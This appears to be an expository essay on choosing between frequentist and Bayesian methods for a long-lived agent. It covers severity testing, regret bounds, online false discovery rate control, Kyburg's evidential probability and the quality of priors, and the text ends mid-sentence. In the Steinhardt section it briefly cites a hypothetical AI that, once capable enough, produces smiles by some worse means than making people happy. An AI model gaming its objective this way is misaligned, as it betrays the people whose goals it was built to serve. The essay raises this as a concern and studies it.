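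Mayo's own account uses error rates to judge a particular claim. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. That probability is the severity with which the hypothesis passes. Rubin (2025) notes that severity is a property of a test, a result and an inference taken together. A test with good long-run error rates can therefore support one conclusion well and another badly.

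The Belgian coin shows how this works. A fair coin gives fewer than 140 heads in about 97% of runs, so the claim that the chance of heads is above 0.50 passes with a severity of 97%. (If the agent chose the direction only after seeing the data, the figure falls to 93%.) Stronger claims do worse:

| Claim about the chance of heads | Severity, given 140 heads in 250 |
|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | 97% |
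| Above 0.53 | 81% |
| Above 0.56 | 47% |
| Above 0.60 | 9% |
| Below 0.60 | 89% |

The last row gives an agent that failed to reject fairness at the 5% level fairly good grounds for saying that the chance of heads is below 0.60.

Mayo mainly objects that Bayes factors can strongly favour a hypothesis that nobody has tested. The statistician George Barnard pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did. For the coin, this hypothesis gives the observed sequence of 250 spins a probability of 1, so the Bayes factor favours it over fairness by 2²⁵⁰ to 1. But the agent could have constructed such a hypothesis for any sequence, so its severity is zero. A Bayesian would answer that there are 2²⁵⁰ such hypotheses and that each deserves a tiny prior. That answer is sound, but it requires the agent to give a prior to every hypothesis it might have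 constructed, including those it never thought of.

A fixed severity threshold is a problem for a lifelong agent because, as *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows, the agent's conclusions do not converge on the truth as its data grow. An agent that accepts any claim with 95% severity will decide that a fair coin favours heads in about 5% of its experiments, whether each experiment has a thousand spins or a billion. The agent can fix this by raising the required severity as the sample grows.

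### Steinhardt's defence

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues against the idea that Bayesian methods are optimal, or would be with unlimited computing power. Steinhardt doesn't find Dutch books worrying, and compares an agent that guards against them to a trader who delays a profitable trading program to make sure no subset of its trades could lose money. Steinhardt also objects that the complete class theorem doesn't identify which Bayesian rule the agent should use, and that many of these rules are terrible.

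The essay also rejects the claim that frequentist methods need strong assumptions about the data. Its main example is a gambler who knows nothing about horses but hears tips from many advisers before each race. The gambler can proceed as follows:

1. Give every adviser the same weight.
2. Before each race, pick an adviser at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow the tip.
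3. After the race, reduce each adviser's weight by a factor that grows with the loss that the tip would have caused.

The gambler's regret is the difference between their own average loss and that of the adviser who turns out best. If the outcomes of a bet never differ by more than $1, there are N advisers and the gambler bets on T races, then with well-chosen factors the expected regret per race is at most

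√(ln N / 2T).

With a billion advisers, this comes to about 10 cents after 1,000 races and 3 cents after 10,000. The races can be correlated in any way, and an enemy who knows the gambler's method may have fixed them in advance. The random choice is essential because an enemy who can predict each bet can make the gambler lose every time, even though one of two advisers who always disagree must be right in at least half of the races.

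Steinhardt contrasts the assumptions behind the two kinds of guarantee, though the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The gambler does well if at least one adviser does well. A Bayesian is sure of doing at least as well as any other method only if the data were drawn from the Bayesian's prior, which Steinhardt thinks very rarely happens. But when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the gambler's best strategy is ordinary Bayesian updating, as Steinhardt notes. The gambler's guarantee also depends on the choice of advisers, much as a Bayesian's depends on the prior. If the gambler admits an adviser for every possible sequence of tips on two-horse races, then N is 2ᵀ and the bound stays at about 59 cents however long the gambling lasts, which is no better than guessing.

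Yudkowsky's reply distinguished laws from tools. When a frequentist algorithm works, he argued, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. Steinhardt's second example was a problem with very many unknown coefficients, most of them zero, which a standard frequentist method can solve quickly but a direct Bayesian calculation cannot. To Yudkowsky, this only showed that the frequentist method is good at finding answers that a Bayesian with unlimited computing power would also endorse. In his view, a theory of knowledge fails if it gives wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior.

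He also doubted that guarantees based on past performance would hold if circumstances changed. His example was an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became capable enough to produce them in some worse way. Steinhardt suggested letting the learner ask its programmers for a small penalty. He added that a Bayesian faces the same danger but hides it by giving it a low prior probability.

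A lifelong agent has neither the good prior nor the unlimited computing power that Yudkowsky's standard assumes, so Steinhardt's guarantees are more useful to it in practice. Those guarantees are relative to the agent's advisers, so if a change makes all the advisers fail, the agent will fail too. In *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, Stucchio questions whether the argument helps frequentism. Steinhardt counts every non-Bayesian method as frequentist, and Stucchio objects that by this logic solving the wave equation would be frequentist physics. Stucchio would call a contest against an adversary game theory. Research on the approach has continued. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys algorithms that predict by correcting past mistakes, with guarantees, including calibration, that hold no matter what outcomes occur.

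### A thousand coins

In the earlier stream of 1,000 coins, of which 10 had a 0.56 chance of heads, about nine in ten alarms (rejections of fairness) were false. More spins barely help. If the agent spins each coin about 540 times instead of 250, a 5% test has a power of 80%, and the agent should expect:

- 8 true alarms, from the 10 biased coins
- 49.5 false alarms, from the 990 fair coins
- 57.5 alarms in all, of which 86% are false

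Most of the alarms still come from fair coins, because the test rejects 5% of those however many spins it uses.

Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) examines a version in which one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test for it errs 5% of the time in either direction. Someone picked at random who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. The philosopher Colin Howson concluded that frequentist testing is "demonstrably unsound". Dethier replies that frequentists never recommended a hypothesis test here. When a case is a random draw from a population with a known frequency, Fisher, Neyman and Mayo all allow the agent to use that frequency in Bayes' rule. If an agent knew that 1 coin in 100 was biased, it could calculate that a coin that set off the alarm had a 14% chance of being biased.

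Dethier also argues that an agent should want more than a high probability of being right. An agent that called every coin in this stream fair without spinning any would be right 99% of the time, but it would call the biased coins fair too. Error rates measure how far a verdict depends on the truth, and many philosophers think knowledge requires this dependence. This is a good reason to care about error rates, though it doesn't reduce the loss to an agent that has thrown away 50 fair coins.

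The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know how common biased coins are. Neyman described a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. If the clinic knew how the true values were distributed, it could use Bayes' formula to improve each estimate, but it has only the error-prone measurements. A lifelong agent is usually in the same position. It can still limit the share of its alarms that are false by controlling a different error rate.

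### Spending an error budget

The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are mistaken, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. The usual method for controlling it needs all the p-values at once, but a lifelong agent has to decide about each coin before it sees the next.

The simplest policy is to divide a fixed error budget of 0.05 among all the tests the agent plans, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 1,000 coins, each test gets a threshold of 0.00005, and its power falls from 80% to about 10%. If the stream of tests has no end, the thresholds must shrink towards zero.

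In Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing, each discovery adds to the budget. The agent might start with 0.05. A test at threshold a reduces the budget by a/(1 − a) if it fails to reject, so an unsuccessful first test at 1% leaves about 0.04. A rejection adds another 0.05. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) compares this increase to a return on an investment. As long as the agent keeps making discoveries, it can go on testing without its thresholds tending towards zero.

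Foster and Stine proved a guarantee about a related quantity, roughly the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) pointed out that this does not in general control the false discovery rate itself, and introduced a rule that does. The rule is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". In a later version, the threshold for test t is

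αₜ = W₀γₜ + (α − W₀) × (the sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discovery times s).

Here α is the target rate and W₀ the part of it that the agent starts with. The γ's are fixed shares that add up to 1 and say how quickly to spend each sum. Take α = 0.05, W₀ = 0.025 and shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Six coins might then go as follows:

| Coin | P-value | From the starting budget | From discoveries | Threshold | Verdict |
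|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0125 | No alarm |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0.0042 | No alarm |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0021 | 0 | 0.0021 | Biased |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.0013 | 0.0125 | 0.0138 | Biased |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0167 | 0.0175 | No alarm |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.0063 | 0.0068 | No alarm |

An ordinary 5% test would have counted coin 2 as a discovery. Coin 4 counts as one only because the discovery at coin 3 had just replenished the budget. A variant called LORD++ adds the full 0.05 to the budget for every discovery after the first, which would raise the threshold for coin 5 to 0.03 and make that coin a discovery too.

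The rule works because it limits the sum of the thresholds, which is roughly the most false alarms the agent should expect. That sum can never exceed 0.025 plus 0.025 for each discovery, which is at most 5% of the number of discoveries once there has been one. The agent doesn't need to know how common biased coins are, because discoveries keep its thresholds high if they are common and its thresholds fall if they are rare.

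In the stream of 1,000 coins, keeping false alarms to about 5% of all alarms would make the agent miss most of the biased coins. Even if it knew the proportions and chose the best single threshold, that threshold would be near 0.00006, and with 540 spins per coin the agent would catch about one of the ten biased coins. To catch eight, it would have to spin each coin about 1,300 times. Error budgets keep the agent from announcing discoveries that the spins don't support, but they can't extract more information from the spins.

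The false discovery rate is also an average over possible histories. A rate of 5% could mean that one alarm in twenty is false in every history, or that every alarm is false in one history out of twenty and none is false in the rest. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) therefore recommends extra constraints when the actual share of false alarms may differ greatly from the average.

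The original proofs also assumed independent p-values, but a lifelong agent that reuses data will often have dependent ones. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to p-values that are positively correlated with their near neighbours. *e-GAI* (2025) covers more complicated dependence by replacing p-values with e-values, but discoveries then can't refill the budget, so the agent gives each test a share of what remains. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) builds LORD into software for automated research.

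### Coverage and the case in hand

A procedure can be right 95% of the time and still give an obviously wrong answer in a particular case. Suppose an agent must estimate a coin's chance of heads, but it ignores the coin and rolls a twenty-sided die. If it rolls a 20, it reports that the chance of heads is between 2 and 3. Otherwise, it reports that the chance is between 0 and 1. The report is correct exactly 95% of the time, but after each roll the agent knows for certain whether that report is correct.

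Nobody would use this procedure, but more sensible ones can have the same fault. Suppose a lottery decides whether the agent gets 100 spins of a coin or 10,000, with equal chances. If the agent always reports the observed share of heads plus or minus 0.082, its intervals contain the coin's true chance of heads about 95% of the time overall. But coverage is about 90% after 100 spins and almost 100% after 10,000. An agent that knows it made 100 spins is therefore overconfident if it claims 95% confidence.

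Frequentists reply that the agent should condition on the number of spins, which means counting only repetitions in which the lottery came out the same way. The agent then reports plus or minus 0.098 after 100 spins and 0.0098 after 10,000, with about 95% coverage in each case. David Cox made this reply well known in 1958 with a similar example about two measuring instruments. Conditioning is legitimate here because the lottery's result has the same probabilities whatever the coin's bias, so by itself it carries no information about the coin. The same reasoning answers the die example.

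Sometimes there is nothing suitable to condition on. Suppose the agent is told that a coin is loaded towards heads, and 250 spins give 105 heads. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.48, entirely below one half. The agent should first doubt what it was told, much as Mayo would suspect a faulty instrument after a wildly unexpected reading. If the information is beyond doubt, this interval is one of the 5% that miss the true value. A frequentist can avoid the problem by building the restriction to values above one half into the procedure, but must do so before the spins.

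Statisticians also don't agree on when an agent should stop conditioning. Each detail that the agent holds fixed makes the imagined repetitions more like the actual case, but if it holds every detail fixed, no other outcomes are left to count. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts Cox's kind of conditioning and another principle that most frequentists accept must agree that error rates are irrelevant once the data have been collected. Statisticians still dispute his proof.

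## The view that available background frequencies should decide

Even committed frequentists allow Bayes' rule when a case is a random draw from a population with known frequencies. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Rochester, proposed a general policy that includes this exception. An agent should use Bayes' theorem when its prior rests on known frequencies, and classical methods such as confidence intervals when it does not. This is an unusually explicit answer to the run-time question, because the agent can often choose a method by checking whether it knows the relevant frequencies.

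The idea has a frequentist precedent in Ronald Fisher's remark, quoted in Kyburg's *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (1993), that "When there really is exact knowledge a priori Bayes' method is available". Kyburg illustrates such knowledge with two urns. The first holds one white ball and one black, and the second holds one white and two black. An experimenter picks an urn with equal chances and draws a ball. If the ball is black, the probability that it came from the first urn is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7. Frequentists and subjectivists agree on this number, though frequentists interpret it as the share of black draws that come from the first urn and subjectivists interpret it as a degree of belief.

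Unlike Fisher, Kyburg did not insist that the prior be exact. If the agent knows only that each urn has at least a 20% chance of being picked, it can apply Bayes' theorem to every prior that fits this knowledge. This gives a range of posterior probabilities, from 16% to 75%.

### One coin, three states of knowledge

Suppose an agent tosses a coin ten times and gets eight heads. Kyburg holds that the agent's conclusion should depend on what it knows about where the coin came from.

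If the coin came from a bag in which 90% of coins are fair and 10% land heads 70% of the time, the agent should use Bayes' theorem. In ten tosses, a fair coin gives exactly 8 heads 4.4% of the time (45 × (1/2)¹⁰), and a biased one does so 23.3% of the time (45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3²). Of 1,000 coins drawn from the bag and tossed ten times each, about 40 fair ones and 23 biased ones will show 8 heads. The posterior probability that this coin is biased is therefore 23/63, or about 37%. This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the posterior is the frequency of biased coins among those from the bag that show 8 heads.

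The agent may know only that between 5% and 20% of the coins in the bag are biased. The Bayes factor is still 5.3 to 1 for bias, so a prior of 5% gives a posterior of 22%, and a prior of 20% gives one of 57%. Kyburg's agent reports the whole range from 22% to 57% and does not pick a number inside it.

Finally, suppose there is no known bag, and the coin is so oddly shaped that records of ordinary coins are no guide. The agent then has no frequencies to use as a prior, so it makes a confidence interval for the chance of heads. The usual formula would run past 1 with so few tosses, but an exact 95% interval goes from 0.44 to 0.97. The three states of knowledge are easiest to compare by what they imply about the next toss:

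| What the agent knows about the bag | Probability that the coin is biased | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of coins are biased | 37% | 57% |
| 5% to 20% of coins are biased | 22% to 57% | 54% to 61% |
| Nothing | No useful limits | 44% to 97% |

Neyman would have objected to the last entry because he took the 95% to describe only the procedure, whereas Kyburg applied it to the particular case. The agent's ten tosses belong to the class of all such samples, and by the reasoning in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), at least 95% of those samples lead to an interval that contains the true value. Unless the agent knows something that puts its sample in a more informative class, it may be 95% sure that its own interval contains the true value. Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for this step from a frequency in a population to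 a probability for one member.

The ranges are often narrow enough to act on. With the earlier stakes, keeping a biased coin costs $10 and discarding a fair one costs $2. Before the tosses, an agent with the 5% to 20% bag expects to lose between $0.50 and $2.00 by keeping the coin and between $1.60 and $1.90 by discarding it, so neither choice is better across the whole range. After 8 heads, it expects to lose at least $2.19 by keeping the coin and at most $1.56 by discarding it, so it should discard the coin.

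Without a known bag, the ranges still overlap. Kyburg (2013), in *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, proposed that the agent first eliminate any option that does worse than another under every distribution it considers possible. The agent might then minimise its worst possible loss, which here also means discarding the coin. Kyburg admitted that rationality alone might justify only the first step.

### Evidential probability

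Kyburg called the theory behind this policy evidential probability. In *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, Peden (2017) traces its development over 40 years from 1961. An evidential probability is an interval [p, q] that relates a statement to a body of knowledge. An agent whose interval for heads is [0.44, 0.97] should not sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for less than 44 cents, or buy one for more than 97 cents.

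In *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, Kyburg complains that a prior stated as a single number doesn't show whether it is a wild guess or a judgement based on long experience. An agent might give heads a probability of 50% because it has never seen such a coin, or because the coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000. Kyburg would assign the interval [0, 1] in the first case and roughly [0.47, 0.53] in the second.

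The body of knowledge has two levels. The evidential corpus contains statements with a very low risk of error, such as records of tosses. The practical corpus contains statements that are probable enough, given the evidential corpus, for the agent to take for granted in its present decision. The stakes determine how probable they must be. In Kyburg's example, Sam and Sally are betting with $100 each and no change, so the most lopsided bet they can make is 99 to 1. They can therefore treat anything more than 99% probable as certain. An agent that needs 99% confidence about the coin must widen its interval for the chance of heads to [0.35, 0.99], so higher stakes leave it with less definite frequencies.

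Statements in the evidential corpus have to meet a higher standard than those in the practical corpus. Kyburg suggested using the square root of the practical level. If the practical level is 0.99, the evidential level is about 0.995, so that two pieces of evidence taken together still reach 0.99.

### Choosing a reference class

The reference class problem is that every individual case belongs to many populations, whose frequencies often differ. Kyburg imagines Tom, a miner and a Baptist. The frequency of surviving the year is 0.917 among miners and 0.950 among Baptist miners, and Tom's chance of survival can't be both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with adequate statistics. This settles Tom's case, but the agent may have good statistics about two classes that overlap without one containing the other, or very poor statistics about the narrowest class.

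Kyburg's later theory has three rules, which the agent applies in order. Two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other.

Under richness, the agent prefers frequencies that take account of how the case arose. In an example adapted from Peden, bag A has 16 coins, 10 of them biased, and bag B has 4 fair coins. Half of the 20 coins are biased, but if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and then draws a coin from that bag, it will get a biased one only 1/2 × 10/16 = 31% of the time. The agent therefore uses 31%. Richness also brings Bayesian reasoning into the system, since a Bayesian calculation combines the share of biased coins with the frequency of each result among them.

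Under the specificity rule, an agent should use the frequency for a subset rather than the frequency for the larger class. The 2,000 spins of American pennies described earlier give a 95% interval of about 43% to 48% for the frequency of heads, while the students' spins of 1960s pennies give about 33% to 35%. An agent about to spin a 1960s penny should use the second interval if the students' coins were typical of their decade.

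The agent then applies the precision rule to the remaining intervals. If one interval lies inside another, the agent uses the narrower one, even if it comes from a more general class. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* gives the example of an agent who knows that between 5% and 99% of today's tosses of a particular £1 coin landed heads, and that between 49% and 51% of tosses of £1 coins in general land heads. This agent should use the general interval. If the remaining intervals conflict, the agent takes the shortest interval that covers them.

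This last step is the least convincing. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) considers someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where 90% of Quakers but only 20% of Republicans are pacifists. The covering interval is 20% to 90%. Yet, as Kyburg concedes, the share of pacifists among Republican Quakers could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the interval summarises the available statistics without limiting the true share. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) recommends using the frequency in the overlap if it is known, and a lifelong agent can sometimes collect the data to find it.

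The agent must also decide which classes to consider. Kyburg rules out artificial ones, such as a class made by joining two unrelated classes with "or", but Peden notes that the grounds for excluding them lie outside the formal system. A Bayesian can fairly reply that Kyburg has moved the judgement from the choice of prior to the choice of classes. One difference is that the agent can later check a class's stated frequency against new data.

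### Learning from earlier problems

Under Kyburg's policy, what the agent learned from earlier problems determines which method it should use on the next one, so memory is unusually important. An agent with no records starts with confidence intervals. Suppose it then examines 40 coins from one bag, thoroughly enough to be sure about each, and finds that 4 are biased. An exact 95% interval for the share of biased coins is 2.8% to 23.7%. If the next coin lands heads 8 times in 10, the agent can now use Bayes' theorem, which gives a 13% to 62% probability that the coin is biased. After 400 coins, 40 of them biased, the interval for the share narrows to 7.2% to 13.4%, and the same 8 heads in 10 give a probability of 29% to 45%.

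*Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (2013) describes a test of Kyburg's method on network usage data. The researchers converted samples of the data into frequency intervals, usually at 90% confidence, and used no prior probabilities.

An agent's records usually consist of its own verdicts, some of which are wrong. If it judged coins by a 5% test on 250 tosses, it would catch almost every coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, but it would also reject about 5% of the fair ones. In a bag where 10% of coins are biased, its records would put the figure at about 14.5%. Knowing its type I error rate, it can correct this:

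(0.145 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.10.

Error control is therefore useful even to an agent that plans to become more Bayesian, because it lets the agent use its past verdicts as priors. The agent still needs some reason to think the next coin comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

### The lottery paradox

Kyburg's agent accepts a statement as settled once it is probable enough, and Kyburg found the best-known problem with this rule. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. An agent that accepts every statement more than 99% probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. If the agent may combine the statements it accepts, it must conclude that no ticket will win, which it knows is false.

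Kyburg removed the contradiction by letting the agent accept "A and B" only if "A and B" is itself probable enough, even if the agent already accepts A and B separately. This makes long arguments harder. A hundred independent statements, each 99% probable, have only a 37% chance of all being true, so the agent has to check how probable its premises are together before it relies on many of them at once.

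Strict Bayesians such as Colin Howson would avoid the problem by accepting no hypotheses and giving each one a probability. Kyburg thought this misdescribed how scientists work. A scientist who looks up the mass of the proton treats the interval in the handbook as certain, and isn't troubled when the next edition has a different one. Accepting hypotheses also saves work. Kyburg cites the philosopher Gilbert Harman's estimate that an agent prepared to update on any combination of 30 pieces of evidence would need about a billion probabilities. This is a strong reason for an agent with limited memory to accept some hypotheses and reconsider them only when problems arise.

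### Updating without conditionalizing

Kyburg acknowledged that evidential probabilities don't always change by conditionalization (updating by Bayes' rule). The Precision and Specificity rules show how they can depart from it.

Suppose an agent knows that coins in general land heads 49% to 51% of the time, and a particular coin has landed heads in all of its first five tosses. The 95% interval for this coin is 47.8% to 100%. The general interval lies inside it, so by Precision the agent gives heads on each later toss a probability of 49% to 51%. A sixth head would change the coin's own interval to 54.1% to 100%, which conflicts with the general interval, so by Specificity the agent would switch to the coin's own interval. If the sixth toss were a tail, the agent would stay at 49% to 51%.

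Now consider the seventh toss. Averaged over the two possible results of the sixth, the agent's future probability of heads is at least

0.49 × 0.541 + 0.51 × 0.49 = 51.5%,

but its present probability is at most 51%. No single Bayesian prior fits both. If the agent accepts every bet that its intervals favour, a bookmaker can turn the gap into a small sure profit, much as in Lewis's argument about updating.

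The agent is behaving like a significance tester, treating the coin as ordinary until a 5% test rejects that. The two-sided p-value is 6.25% for five heads in five tosses and 3.1% for six in six, so the test rejects at the sixth head. If the agent knew how biases were distributed among coins, it could use Bayes' theorem and its probability would rise smoothly. Peden notes that the two ways of updating agree when all the frequencies are exact and the new evidence consists of new joint distributions.

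Kyburg could point to a theorem that, for any finite set of statements, some coherent set of probabilities fits inside the agent's intervals at any one time. The sure losses therefore come only from bets made at different times. This is less reassuring for a lifelong agent than for a scientist who analyses one experiment. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, though sympathetic to Kyburg, finds the intervals unattractive as a guide to ideally rational decisions.

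### Whether ignorance has a prior

Many Bayesians would say that the agent with no known bag doesn't need a different method, because it can use a prior that expresses ignorance. If it starts with a uniform prior over the chance of heads and sees 8 heads in 10 tosses, it should assign a probability of 9/12, or 75%, to heads on the next toss.

Kyburg thought that precise priors contain more information than an ignorant agent has. In one example, an agent with no evidence gives a 1% probability to drawing a purple ball, and would raise this to 2% for the second ball if the first were purple. It also treats the draws as exchangeable, so their order doesn't matter. These probabilities imply that the long-run share of purple balls has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01 × 0.02 − 0.01² = 0.0001, so its standard deviation is 0.01. A share of 11% is ten standard deviations above the mean. By Chebyshev's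 inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from a mean, the agent must be at least 99% sure, before drawing any balls, that the share is below 11%.

A Bayesian may answer that an agent with those two opinions was not ignorant, and should have chosen different ones. Bayesians also argue that classical methods rely on unstated priors. For example, if a measurement's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the reading is 10, a classical statistician can calculate with 68% confidence that the true value lies between 9 and 11. A uniform prior over all possible values gives the same answer. Kyburg replied that the calculation needs only the distribution of errors, and that agreement with a uniform prior doesn't prove that anyone assumed one. He also objected that a coherent subjective prior, unlike a claim about errors, cannot turn out to be false. Howson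 (2012), in *Modelling uncertain inference*, endorsed much of Kyburg's criticism of subjective Bayesians, especially of their Dutch book arguments, but defended a version of Bayesianism that treats the probability rules as a logic.

Compromising by using a whole set of priors can stop the agent from learning. If some priors in the set give heads on the next toss a probability near 1 whatever the earlier results, and others give it a probability near 0, the range of posteriors stays close to 0 to 1 however many tosses the agent sees. Philosophers call this inertia. Kyburg's agent avoids it by replacing that range with the confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.97, which lies inside the range. In *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) describe the policy as typically using Bayesian estimates unless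 a classical estimate is more precise and lies within them. Kyburg and Teng (2013), in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, addressed the dispute with a betting contest between a Bayesian and a player who used confidence intervals.

### Williamson's hybrid

The philosopher Jon Williamson combined Kyburg's use of frequencies with the Bayesian requirement of exact degrees of belief. *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) sets three norms for an agent's degrees of belief. They should be probabilities, they should be calibrated to the agent's evidence, and they should otherwise equivocate between the basic outcomes, which means staying as close to equal as the evidence permits. Williamson measures this closeness by entropy, which for two outcomes is highest when each has a probability of 50%.

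Williamson's agent finds an interval by Kyburg's methods, then picks the most equivocal number inside it, which for a coin is the one closest to 0.50. For the oddly shaped coin with 8 heads in 10, the interval for heads is [0.44, 0.97], so the agent's degree of belief in heads is 0.50. With 80 heads in 100, the interval would be [0.71, 0.87] and the degree of belief 0.71. As Radzvilas and colleagues explain, exact beliefs let the agent choose whichever action has the highest expected payoff, so it doesn't need a special rule for overlapping intervals.

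This agent doesn't conditionalize either. It knows that 5% to 20% of the coins in the bag are biased, so it starts with a 20% belief that its coin is biased, the permitted value closest to 50%. Updating on 8 heads in 10 tosses would raise that belief to 57%. But if the agent calibrates again after the tosses, the evidence permits any value from 22% to 57%, and it chooses 50%.

The answer also depends on what the agent equivocates about. If it considers the next toss instead of the type of coin, the permitted range for the probability of heads is 54% to 61% and it chooses 54%, which corresponds to a belief of only 22% that the coin is biased. An agent that follows Williamson therefore has to decide which outcomes are basic before deciding what to believe. *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian* objects to some of the constraints that Williamson's norm generates and offers a different norm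 that starts from probability densities.

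## The view that expected accuracy should decide

Under Kyburg's rule, the agent's choice of method depends on what it knows. On another view, the agent should use whichever procedure it expects to bring its conclusions closest to the truth, whether a Bayesian or a frequentist invented it.

When the question is whether a coin is fair, accuracy can mean the share of correct verdicts. Suppose that every biased coin the agent meets has a 0.56 chance of heads. The one-sided 5% test on 250 spins gives the wrong verdict on about 4% of fair coins and 42% of biased ones. The agent would get more verdicts right by using the test than by calling every coin fair, but only if more than about 7% of the coins are biased.

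Statisticians usually judge an estimate of a coin's chance of heads by its mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimate and the true chance, averaged over the samples that might have occurred. They can say exactly when a Bayesian estimate has a lower mean squared error than a frequentist one.

### How good a prior has to be

In 1994 the statisticians Francisco Samaniego and Dana Reneau asked which priors improve an estimate. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, explain the answer. The frequentist estimates the chance of heads by the observed share F. The Bayesian takes a weighted average of F and a prior guess g:

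B = aF + (1 − a)g,

where a, the weight on the data, is at least 0 and less than 1. If the prior counts for as much as m tosses and the agent makes n real ones, then a = n / (n + m).

Mean squared error is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. The observed share has no bias, so its error is just its sampling variance, σ². The Bayesian estimate has a smaller variance, a²σ², but the guess pulls it away from the true chance θ by (1 − a)(g − θ) on average. The Bayesian therefore has the lower error if

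a²σ² + (1 − a)²(g − θ)² < σ².

Subtracting a²σ² from both sides and dividing by (1 − a)²σ² gives

(g − θ)² / σ² < (1 + a) / (1 − a).

The left side is the squared distance of the guess from the truth, in units of sampling variance. The right side is never below 1, so a guess within one standard error of the truth helps whatever its weight. The right side grows without limit as *a* approaches 1, so even a guess far from the truth helps if its weight is small enough. Neath and Langenfeld conclude that a Bayesian loses only when both "misguided" and "stubborn".

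Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin 25 times. The sampling variance is 0.25/25 = 0.01, so the standard error is 0.1. A prior guess of 0.8 is three standard errors from the truth, so the left side is 9. The right side exceeds 9 when a is above 0.8, so the prior helps only if the guess counts for fewer than 6.25 tosses. The next table compares this guess with a much better one. Each entry is the Bayesian's mean squared error divided by the frequentist's, so the prior helps when the entry is below 1.

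| Tosses the prior counts for | Guess of 0.8 | Guess of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 2.50 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 5.80 | 0.20 |

The bad guess can reduce the error by at most 10%, while putting too much weight on it makes the error several times larger. The theorem is therefore a better argument for weak priors than for priors in general.

For a coin, the condition can also be written as

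(g − θ)² < θ(1 − θ) × (1/n + 2/m).

The right side stays above 2θ(1 − θ)/m for every n, so a guess of 0.8 that counts for five tosses improves the estimate of a fair coin's chance of heads at every sample size, although the improvement shrinks as the data grow. By the same formula, the earlier agent gave its prior too much weight. That prior counted for 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, but with 250 spins of a coin that has a 0.56 chance of heads, a guess of one half helps only if it counts for fewer than about 190 tosses.

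Neath and Langenfeld extended the comparison to 95% intervals, penalizing each interval by how far it misses the truth plus 0.025 times its length. The Bayesian interval can again have a lower average penalty if the guess is given a suitable weight, however bad the guess is. More than four-fifths of the frequentist interval's penalty comes from its length, so a shorter interval can miss a little more often and still have a lower penalty. But a frequentist has good reason to reject this way of scoring. In the coin example, a guess of 0.8 that counts for 6.25 tosses gives an interval about 11% shorter than the frequentist one, and a normal approximation puts its coverage at about 92%. Someone who was promised 95% coverage will not care that the average penalty is lower. An agent that chooses between the methods by expected accuracy must therefore first choose how to score mistakes.

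### Estimating the quality of a prior from past problems

The agent can't check the condition directly, because it contains θ, which the agent is trying to estimate. Substituting the observed share for θ is risky. A fair coin gives 17 or more heads in 25 tosses about 5% of the time. If the agent sees 17 heads from such a coin, a share of 0.68, its guess of 0.8 seems to be only 1.3 standard errors off, and the formula gives a limit of 76 tosses on how much the guess can count, when the true limit is about 6.

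A lifelong agent has better evidence because it has made such guesses before. Across many problems with the same σ² and the same a, the prior improves average accuracy if and only if the *average* squared distance meets the condition. The agent can estimate that average without learning any coin's true chance of heads. It averages the squared gaps between its guesses and the observed shares, then subtracts σ², because these exceed the squared distances from the truth by σ² on average. If its guesses are always three standard errors off, its estimate of the left side of the condition is 9 give or take 6 after one problem, which is nearly useless, but 9 give or take 0.9 after fifty.

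The agent can go further and take the prior itself from its records, a method that the statistician Herbert Robbins named empirical Bayes in the 1950s. Suppose the agent has tossed 200 coins 25 times each. The shares of heads average 0.50 and have a variance of 0.0125. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.01, so the remaining 0.0025 must come from real differences between the coins, whose chances of heads have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best weight on the data for the next coin is

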